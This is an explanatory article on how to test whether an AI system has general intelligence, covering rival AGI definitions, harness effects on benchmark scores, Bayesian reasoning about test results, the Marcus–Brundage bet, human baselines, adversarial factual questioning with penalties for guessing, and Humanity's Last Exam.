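# Testing an Early AGI System: Which Results Would Show General Intelligence

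## What a test for general intelligence is meant to find

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, in an article about military technology. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess.

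Suppose a developer has trained a new system that does well on nearly everything the staff try, including exam questions, programming jobs, letters and puzzles. These successes do not show whether it is AGI, because a system with general ability and a system with a large stock of separate skills could both achieve them. The first would also cope with tasks that nobody has tried yet, while the second would fail at tasks its skills did not cover. An examiner (the person or team that chooses the tasks and judges the answers) has to tell the two apart from a limited number of trials. The question became public in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that he named no definition and no test.

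### Model, harness and run

Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that are set during training. The developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers step by step so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of one) that actually came next. Further training rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct sum or working code. Recent models also produce long intermediate working, called reasoning, before they answer. An examiner therefore cannot tell from a correct answer alone whether it came from an ability or from something very similar in the training data.

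A model writes an answer one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This random choice, called sampling, means the same question can get different answers. Small chances of error also add up over a long task. If a system gets each of twenty steps right 97% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, it will complete only about 54% of its attempts. Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, warn that repeating a task can give "wildly different results", especially when the task has many steps. A demonstration usually shows only one run, meaning one attempt by a system at one task, while a claim about what the system can do covers many runs.

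By itself, a model only continues text. The harness is the software around it that supplies instructions, keeps a memory of what has happened and connects the model to tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that the harness can have a very large effect on a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In the benchmark's official harness, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the same model scored 38.3%. These are a developer's figures for its own product, on public games that the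 benchmark's makers refuse to count as a measure of progress. However, any advantage from having seen the games before would have raised both scores, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

A test can assess the model alone or the model with its harness. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and users deal with the whole. They admit that this has an odd result, similar to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when they pick up a calculator.

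### Four definitions and the tests they lead to

The best-known definition of AGI is the commercial one in OpenAI's Charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps AGI in the company's mission and offers no newer definition. An examiner using the Charter's definition would collect real jobs and compare the system's output with that of people who do them for a living. Money is a convenient measure, but some abilities that people associate with intelligence have no clear price, and a system might be able to do a job that the law or its owners never let it do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) raise both objections in *Levels of AGI*.

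The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, rejects the economic definition. According to its *ARC-AGI Series*, a developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at any known task, which hides how well the system learns. So the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its test therefore uses new tasks and measures how much experience the system needs, counted in moves. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 moves and the system takes 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. A year earlier, ARC Prize (2025) used a looser definition, under which AGI arrives when nobody can find a task that is easy for people and hard for AI.

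In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To specify what that includes, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that researchers derived from a century of psychological test results. Their framework has ten areas, including mathematics, working memory, storing new long-term memories, and speed. Each area counts for a tenth of the score, and only 100% counts as AGI. They say they are measuring human-level AI and make no prediction about which jobs it could take over.

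*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems on two scales instead of setting a single threshold for general intelligence. Depth is how well a system does a task compared with people, and breadth is the range of tasks it can do that well. Depth has five grades above "No AI". "Emerging" means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the median of adults who have the skill, "Expert" at least the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at least the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Breadth is either narrow or general, and a general system must be able to learn new skills. Under this scheme, the Go-playing program AlphaGo was a narrow Virtuoso system, and the chatbots of 2023 were Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" fits most earlier definitions of AGI, while OpenAI's definition is closer to "Virtuoso".

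The weak part of the DeepMind paper is its breadth scale, which has only two values, narrow and general. As Scientific American noted, the paper does not specify which tasks an examiner should use, or how many a system must pass to count as general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale treats generality as either present or absent. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), uses a graded scale instead, and its fourth level requires success across most human cognitive domains.

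Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend on what the test is meant to find. Suppose a developer has bought training data for several hundred office occupations that together make up most paid work by value. The resulting system drafts contracts, closes accounts and maintains software without supervision, and does so better than the people in those jobs. But it stores nothing between sessions, and in an unfamiliar game it needs ten times as many moves as a person.

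| Definition | What decides the matter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | It outperforms people in most paid work, unsupervised | AGI |
| ARC Prize | It learns a new game far less efficiently than people do | Not AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | It stores no new long-term memories, which costs a tenth of the score | Not AGI; 90% at best |
| Morris and colleagues | It has great depth in many tasks but is poor at learning new ones | High on depth; breadth open to dispute |

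More testing would not make the verdicts in the four rows agree, because the four definitions measure different things. A system with the opposite strengths, which learned every new game quickly but could not do any job, would swap the first two verdicts. Definitions also disagree about real systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against rival families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and learning efficiency did not, and the economic definitions gave no verdict because evidence that the systems could replace labour was lacking. One author did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results are little guide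 to the systems of late 2026. They do show that people can agree about what a system did and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Why tests made for people can mislead

An employer who hires based on an exam relies on the fact that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this correlation to a single underlying quantity, the g factor. Others dispute that explanation. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, told Scientific American that intelligence tests capture the values and conditions of their time. The dispute hardly matters to the employer, who needs only the correlation to extend the result from the few tasks on the exam to the thousands left out.

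An examiner can't infer broad ability from an AI system's exam score as they can from a person's. A lawyer who has passed the bar exam can almost certainly also read a calendar and notice that a page is missing from a file, but a model trained on legal text can get the same mark without being able to do either. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says that passing the bar exam or the medical boards gives little guarantee of expert work in messy conditions. Models of that period answered doctoral-level science questions but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

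This pattern, with abilities far above human level in some areas and below it in others, is usually called a jagged profile. Hendrycks and colleagues found one in GPT-5, which got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the word "jagged" imprecise. It argues that models reason well only where the training data cover a subject and a program can check the answers, while people's reasoning has no such limit. If that were right, an examiner would know where to look for failures. But the paper was written when the best systems scored below 1% on its games. By September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra in its maker's preferred harness needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Unless training on similar games explains that result, the claim that models reason well only under those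 two conditions looks doubtful.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues more radically that, because abilities arrive at different times, there is no clear point at which AGI has been reached, and policy should focus on a few dangerous abilities, such as expert virology and sophisticated cyberattack. This is sensible advice for deciding on safeguards, but it does not help a developer who wants to know how the system will handle tasks that nobody has listed.

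Earlier proposals for a test mostly relied on a single achievement. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires machines to do the jobs people are paid to do. The coffee test, which many attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. From any of these achievements we could infer a good deal about a person's other abilities, but not about those of a system with a jagged profile. Morris and colleagues add that in practice Turing's game has often shown how easy people are to fool. No test is generally accepted today, as the AGI Society confirmed in its September 2026 review.

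### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can wrongly conclude that its system has general intelligence. This directly harms customers who give the system work it cannot do. In 2025, Science News reported that generative models still routinely fabricated information in legal briefs. The indirect harms may be greater, because declaring a system AGI can change company valuations, prompt regulation and alter what parties to a contract owe each other, as Aguilera Briones argues. OpenAI's own conduct also depends on such a judgement, because its Charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI overrated a rival, it could give up its own programme unnecessarily.

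The opposite error is to miss generality that is present. The developer then chooses controls and security for a weaker system than the one it has, and others may discover the system's full abilities first. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in the official harness could have led to this error if nobody had read the logs. A system correctly judged not to be AGI may still be unsafe. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that a system can be a national security concern even if it falls short of some definitions of AGI because it cannot fold clothes.

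Caution also has drawbacks, though they are sometimes small. Altman recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights (the trained numbers) of GPT-2, an early model. He now calls the worry misplaced, but says it led to the company's later habit of releasing systems in stages. This is only one early case. If a system really is general, failing to recognize that could do far more harm than releasing it late.

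A bare harness can hide a model's ability, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a tailored one can supply what the model lacks, so guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. When researchers gave Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 a harness developed on a few of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, its score on a variant of one game rose from 0.0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game stayed at 0.0%. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as proof that the harness contained its designers' strategies, which did not transfer to games the designers had not seen. ARC Prize now reports two scores for each model, one from a minimal harness that is the same for every developer and one from a harness that uses the developer's own memory features.

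## Fixing the claim, the system and the pass mark before testing

An examiner who decides what counts as success after seeing the results can usually find an interpretation that suits them. Each side of the AGI debate accuses the other of something like this. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a cycle in which a company releases an AI that does amazing things, and a critic then finds trivial tasks it fails and argues that those are the ones that require true intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who say AGI has arrived have weakened the term, which used to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions and now often means high benchmark scores. An examiner can avoid both problems by writing a plan before the first probe (a question, task or set of tasks meant to reveal whether a system has a certain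 ability).

### The written test plan

The plan can fit on one page. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new system matches ordinary adults at work done on a computer. It might write:

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | AGI here means that the system can do, or learn within a working day, the computer-based tasks that most adults can do or learn in that time |
| System | The weights saved on 1 October, with version 3 of the harness, a code editor, no web search and no connection to outside networks |
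| Memory | The system keeps notes during a task and starts each new task without them |
| Effort and budget | Highest reasoning setting; at most eight hours and $200 of computing per run |
| Human baseline | 300 adults from the general population, with the same instructions and tools |
| Runs | Twenty per task, all of which count |
| Supports the claim | The system beats the median person in each of ten areas |
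| Counts against the claim | The system does worse than 95% of people in any area |

A result between the last two rows leaves the question open, and the developer should accept that in advance.

The definition of AGI comes first because it alone can decide whether a system qualifies. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Jensen Huang had said that AGI was already here months before GPT-6 Astra came out. His working definition was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, which one lucky hit would satisfy. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had a more demanding definition, a system that could handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, and he considered himself "70 to 80%" of the way there. Much of the difference between their views comes from their definitions.

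A definition that requires autonomy, as the OpenAI Charter's does, also needs a rule about human help. Before testing, the testers have to decide whether a run still counts if a person corrects the system halfway through a task.

The plan has to identify the system exactly, including its harness. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness. The examiner also has to exclude other systems' achievements. Within days of the AGI claims for Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof is little evidence of Astra's abilities because, as the AGI Society notes, OpenAI says a more capable internal model produced it and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

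A system that learns is harder to specify before testing because it may change during the test. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, object that most proposed tests measure ability at a single moment, although a general system must adapt. They would also measure how quickly performance improves with practice and how much the system already knew. An examiner can do this by saving a copy of the system, starting every task from that copy and letting it learn during the task. In a second series, the system could keep its memory between tasks, which would show whether earlier learning helps. Bieger and colleagues consider it futile to look for a single test or standard battery, since the right test depends on the system and on what the examiner wants to find out.

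### How far a result should move the odds

A pass mark does not tell the examiner how much a pass should change their mind. For that they need the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for using it is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds given to the claim before the test, and the posterior odds are those given afterwards. Suppose the examiner starts with a 10% probability that the system is general, which is odds of 1 to 9. The system passes a probe that 90% of general systems would pass but only 10% of narrow ones, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 9 to 9, or a probability of 50%. A colleague who started at 1% would reach only about 8% on the same evidence. If the examiner publishes the ratio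 along with the conclusion, readers can apply it to their own prior odds.

These pass rates are estimates. The examiner can measure the rate for narrow systems by giving the probe to older models that everyone agrees are not general. No AI system is undisputedly general, so the examiner has to judge the rate for general systems from how people do on the probe.

The table shows what different probes would do to a prior of 10%. The pass rates are invented.

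| Probe | General systems pass | Narrow systems pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe in the example | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| A professional exam with many past papers online | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| An everyday task, such as noticing that a file lacks a page | 99% | 80% | 12% | 0.6% |
| An original scientific discovery | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8.2% |

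Passing the professional exam is very weak evidence of general intelligence, because narrow systems pass it nearly as often as general ones. The everyday task is useful mainly when a system fails it, because a general system almost never would. Making a scientific discovery would be much stronger evidence than failing to make one, since most people never do and we would expect a general system to fail too.

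Examiners can multiply the ratios from several probes only if the results are independent, meaning that a narrow system that passes one probe is no more likely than before to pass the next. Four independent probes like the first one would have a combined ratio of 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561, which would turn odds of 1 to 9 into 729 to 1, a probability of more than 99.8%. Four puzzles of the same type aren't independent. Suppose one narrow system in ten has been trained on this type of puzzle and solves all of them, while the other nine solve none. Any narrow system that passes the first puzzle must then be a trained one, and it will pass the other three as well. Even if a general system that passed the first puzzle were certain to pass the rest, the four passes together would have a ratio of 9, the same as one pass, and the probability would stay at 50%. A fifth probe of a completely different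 kind would provide more evidence than the last three puzzles.

Leaked answers limit the ratio in a similar way. If there is a 5% chance that the answers were in the training data, and a system that has seen them will pass, then narrow systems pass at least 5% of the time. The ratio therefore can't exceed 20, however difficult the probe is.

### Armstrong's case for unannounced tests

A pass is the strongest evidence of general intelligence when a narrow system would have had little chance of passing. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *General intelligence test* that examiners can achieve this by keeping their choice of test completely open. He takes the "no free lunch" theorems to mean that no algorithm performs well in every environment, so he defines a general intelligence as one that doesn't behave stupidly in a new environment.

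Armstrong sees the Turing test as a way to catch a machine being stupid. A programmer who knows the questions beforehand can write a program that does nothing but answer them. Turing's judge can raise any subject, which allows far too many possible conversations to prepare answers for. But Armstrong suspected that conversation might still be too limited, because people produce millions of examples of it on the internet every hour and a clever enough program could learn from them. Developers have since trained language models on this sort of text, so his suspicion looks well founded.

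He would therefore let the examiner pick any real-world problem, keep it secret until the test begins, and change the rules or even cheat. The problem may be quite ordinary, but a developer that can't rule anything out can't prepare a narrow system for it, so only a general system could be expected to cope. Secrecy raises the likelihood ratio for a pass because it lowers the pass rate of narrow systems much more than that of general ones.

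The argument supports conclusions from success more than conclusions from failure. In the discussion under his post, Armstrong conceded that his criteria were unfair to the AI, and that he could think of no method with both good sensitivity (the share of general systems that pass) and good specificity (the share of narrow systems that fail). An examiner who may use any trick will catch most narrow systems but will also fail some general ones.

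Readers also objected that people would fail such tests. One imagined a world where whatever has happened before becomes less likely to happen again, so ordinary learning from experience would mislead people. Another thought such exotic cases were unnecessary, since plenty of people can't find a typo in a web page's code. Armstrong accepted that humans are stupid in many domains and concluded that general intelligence is a matter of degree. A failure should therefore count against the system only if most people who face the same surprise do better. One commenter compared the people in a Turing test to the control rats in a drug trial, which can't fail because they set the standard.

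A written plan can leave the choice of tests open. The examiner can record how many tests there will be, who will choose them and how the judges will score them, while keeping the tests secret from the developer. The number needs to be fixed because every system and every person does something badly, and an examiner who could keep testing indefinitely would eventually find it.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

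The best-known pass mark set in advance comes from a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, gives the terms. Brundage wins if a panel of judges finds that AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

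| Task | What the judges could disagree about |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow an unseen film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Films that are deliberately unclear |
| 2. Reliably answer questions about a new novel, including what the text only implies | How many wrong answers are acceptable |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without obvious inventions | What is engaging, and which errors are obvious |
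| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | How many games "almost any" means |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Whether one good brief is enough |
| 6. Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain description or by working with a non-expert | Which programs to choose, as some are far harder than others |
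| 7. Write Pulitzer-level fiction and non-fiction books with little or no human help | Literary taste |
| 8. Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human help | Literary taste |
| 9. Make Nobel-level discoveries with little or no human help | Whether a recent discovery has really changed its field |
| 10. Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a program can verify | Little, since a later clarification requires 20 successes on 20 papers |

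Tasks 7 to 9 are the most open to dispute, because prizes reflect taste and the importance of a discovery can take years to become clear. For the two writing tasks, one reader of Marcus and Brundage suggested mixing the AI's work with prize-winning books or scripts that the judges had never read, to see whether they could pick it out. Another complained that the bet did not make clear whether the AI had to succeed repeatedly, so a single legal brief without invented cases might count as success. Task 10 is the only one for which Marcus and Brundage have set both a number of attempts and a required score.

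Other terms of the bet would be useful in any test plan. A developer can't use ten completely separate systems for the tasks, although some tailoring to each task is allowed. Resources should stay around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robotics. However, the judges may credit a task as feasible even if no system has attempted it, which would make the result less clear.

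The threshold of eight successes also demands more than ordinary adult ability. The two men say that four tasks are what one might expect of ordinary adults, two require expert ability and four push the limits of the most proficient humans. A system that did everything in the first two groups would still need two successes from the last. Brundage could therefore lose even if AI matched ordinary adults on every task in the first group. Both men agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. But a result of six would be weak evidence against it, at least for an examiner whose standard is a typical adult.

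If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. In an ordinary bet, someone taking Brundage's side would need to be about 91% sure of winning to accept those terms. But both have promised to donate their own amount whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charity, and the odds are weaker evidence of their beliefs than if the money were at risk. An early forecast on the public Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, based on 54 forecasters.

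On 3 September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, not one of its judges, and sceptics like him had no early access to the model. By early October, there was no public sign that the judges had ruled on any task.

Some tasks may be closer to completion than Marcus's remark suggests. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of past forecasts, agreed with his prediction that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025, but its author thought AI could perhaps already do the reading task. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports on MirrorCode, a programming test in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251. METR and the research institute Epoch AI, which ran the test,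 believe the same work would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. The result is impressive but doesn't meet the terms of task 6, in which the system starts from a description or a conversation with a non-expert and has no finished program to imitate. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof also falls short of task 10, because it concerns one proof that OpenAI chose and the task requires twenty from different areas of mathematics.

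### Which people to compare the system with

The verdict can depend as much on the human baseline as on the definition. The baseline is the results of a described group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Suppose the median adult finds 40% of the errors in a set of contracts, the median lawyer finds 85%, and the system finds 70%. A developer testing for ordinary human abilities would pass the system, but a law firm that wants to replace its lawyers would fail it, as would an examiner using the OpenAI Charter's definition.

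Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because many real-world tasks depend on abilities developed through education. University volunteers or people chosen at random from the whole world would set a different standard. A commenter on *General intelligence test* pointed out that a barely literate person answering in writing might do poorly on questions that supposedly confuse only machines.

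The people in the sample should have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. Burnell and colleagues warn that a history test, for example, no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the web during it. Giving people web access too makes the comparison fair, but the test then measures how well both can search.

Their method places the system at a percentile of the human sample in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They suggest that a system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real-world settings, while one below the median in any faculty would probably struggle in some. But being above the median in all ten is a severe standard. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is higher, but still less than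 half. Even under the example plan, where failure means doing worse than 95% of people in some area, up to 40% of the baseline group could fail.

That strictness makes sense if AGI means covering the full range of human abilities, because an employer can hire one person for their memory and another for their social skills. If the question is whether the system resembles a typical adult, the examiner should allow it as many weak areas as people in the sample usually have.

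An expert baseline raises the standard further. If a system has to match lawyers at law and chemists at chemistry, no individual could pass the same test. Burnell and colleagues also consider a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, but say that even this would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability. With the 300 people in the example plan, the 99th percentile would depend on the scores of about three of them.

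## Questioning the system adversarially about facts

Once the plan is written, the examiner can begin with questions of fact, which are easy to ask and quick to mark. The examiner would learn little from an ordinary quiz or a professional exam. Factual questioning is adversarial when the examiner chooses questions that a system would probably get wrong if it were only recalling or imitating text. Language models write fluently whether or not they have any basis for an answer, so the examiner needs questions where fluency doesn't help.

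### Seven kinds of question

The examiner can start with a question that is easy to check but whose answer nobody is likely to have published, such as "Which two European capitals with six-letter English names are closest together?" A few minutes with a map give the answer, Tirana and Skopje. A system that relies on familiar text might say Vienna and Bratislava, a well-known pair of neighbours, although Bratislava has ten letters. To check that the answer isn't online, the examiner can copy a step that Phan, Gatti and colleagues took for their set of expert questions, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). They looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, and removed those whose answers a person could easily find.

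Other questions require the system to combine two facts from unrelated subjects, such as "How old was the author of *Frankenstein* when astronomers discovered Neptune?" Mary Shelley was born in August 1797 and Neptune was discovered in September 1846, so she was 49. Few texts mention both dates. If the system gets this wrong, the examiner should ask for each date separately to find out whether it lacked a fact or failed to combine two facts it had.

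The examiner can also ask questions with false premises, such as "Why did Norway leave the European Union?" Norway never joined, but a system that imitates explanations of why countries leave such organizations may supply reasons anyway. The examiner should mix in questions that sound just as odd but have true premises, so that a system can't pass by objecting to everything. One example is why Greenland left the European Economic Community, which it did in 1985.

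An examiner can ask the system a question that nobody can answer, such as what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday. No record of this survives, so a good response is that the answer is unknown. The examiner can also ask about facts that somebody knows but the system probably doesn't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

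Altered puzzles can reveal when a system recalls a familiar answer instead of working out the new one. In a traditional puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of the three. He can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat with the cabbage, so he needs seven crossings. If the examiner makes the boat big enough for all of them, he needs only one. A system that solves the original and still replies "seven" to the new version is probably repeating the original answer.

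After a correct answer, the examiner can ask the system to derive it another way. Suppose the system says that ten people who all shake hands with each other once make 45 handshakes, because 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45. It should also be able to reach 45 by adding 9 + 8 + 7 and so on down to 1. Since textbooks contain both methods, the examiner should then change the situation, for example by having two of the ten refuse to shake hands with each other, which makes the total 44.

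Finally, the examiner can press the system to abandon a correct answer. If it says the capital of Australia is Canberra, the examiner might claim to be a geographer and insist it is Sydney. A system that never changes its answers would pass this test without understanding anything, so the examiner should also offer good reasons against some of its wrong answers. Suppose the examiner challenges 100 right answers with bad arguments and 100 wrong answers with good ones. A system that changes 5 of the right answers and 90 of the wrong ones is responding to the quality of the arguments, while one that changes 90 of each is just deferring to the examiner.

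### Scoring guesses and admissions of ignorance

The examiner should decide what counts as correct before asking anything. The correct response to the question about Norway is to reject the premise, and the correct response to the one about Caesar is to say that nobody knows. On other questions, "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong, but accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, counts it the same as a mistake. A system can therefore expect to score highest by always guessing, since even a small chance of a point is better than none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth might give some.

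They propose telling the system how confident it should be before it answers, and setting a penalty to match. For a confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the system has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The September 2025 version of the paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

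| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | No difference |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = +0.60 | Answer |

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, one admits ignorance, while the other guesses and gets 10 right. Plain accuracy ranks the guesser higher, by 70% to 60%. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the honest system scores 60 and the guesser scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

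Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues say the instructions must state the threshold, because otherwise a system can't know how cautious to be. An examiner can also vary the threshold. A system that can judge its own chances of being right will answer fewer questions at a threshold of 90% than at 50%, and a larger share of its answers will be right. The number of questions it attempts matters too, because a system that always says "I don't know" never makes a mistake but is useless.

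Asking for a confidence figure with every answer gives more detail. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The table shows two invented systems that each gave 100 answers at each confidence level.

| Stated confidence | System A: correct | System B: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 50 |
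| 50% | 52 | 53 |
| 90% | 89 | 57 |

Both systems got 160 of 300 answers right, but only A's confidence helps much in deciding which answers to trust. The root mean square calibration error is a common measure of this difference. To calculate it, the examiner squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each row, averages the squares, and takes the square root. The result is about 1 percentage point for A and 26 for B.

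Besides measuring calibration, the examiner should check that B gives correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. If B gave every answer a confidence of 53%, its calibration error would fall almost to zero, but the scores would not help users tell which answers were wrong.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known difficult test of academic knowledge is Humanity's Last Exam, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions for it, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

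Contributors first had to try their questions on the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. According to Phan and colleagues, an exact-answer question advanced only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these to 6,000 candidates. The public exam has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep others private to detect models that do well only on the published ones.

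The first three rows below come from the Nature version of the exam's paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The other rows come from *HLE-Verified* (2026), in which Zhai, Wang and colleagues tested newer models in February 2026 on the questions without images, before and after correcting the exam.

| Model | Accuracy, original exam | Calibration error, original exam | Accuracy, corrected exam |
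|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | – |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | – |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.35% | 45 | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95% | 40 | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42% | 56 | 48.2% |

The earliest scores were low by design, since GPT-4o and o1 were used to filter out questions they could answer. Those scores show that people could find questions these models failed, but they don't measure how much the models knew. A later model might have scored a little higher just because nobody had removed the questions it could answer. That advantage was probably small, since Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the exam and scored only 7.8%. Most of the rise to around 40% therefore looks like real improvement on questions of this type, unless the public answers got into training data. Developers have released stronger models since February.

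The filter kept questions that models failed, so it also tended to keep questions with wrong official answers. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later audited the exam and removed or revised faulty questions, but still estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%. If the key were wrong in every disputed case, a flawless system would score about 85%. A score close to 100% would then suggest that the system had seen the answer key in training.

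Zhai and colleagues, from Alibaba and its Qwen team, found many more problems. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. On the text-only questions where they changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Its calibration error on the whole text-only exam fell from 45 to 36, because a wrong answer key makes a confident correct answer count as a confident mistake.

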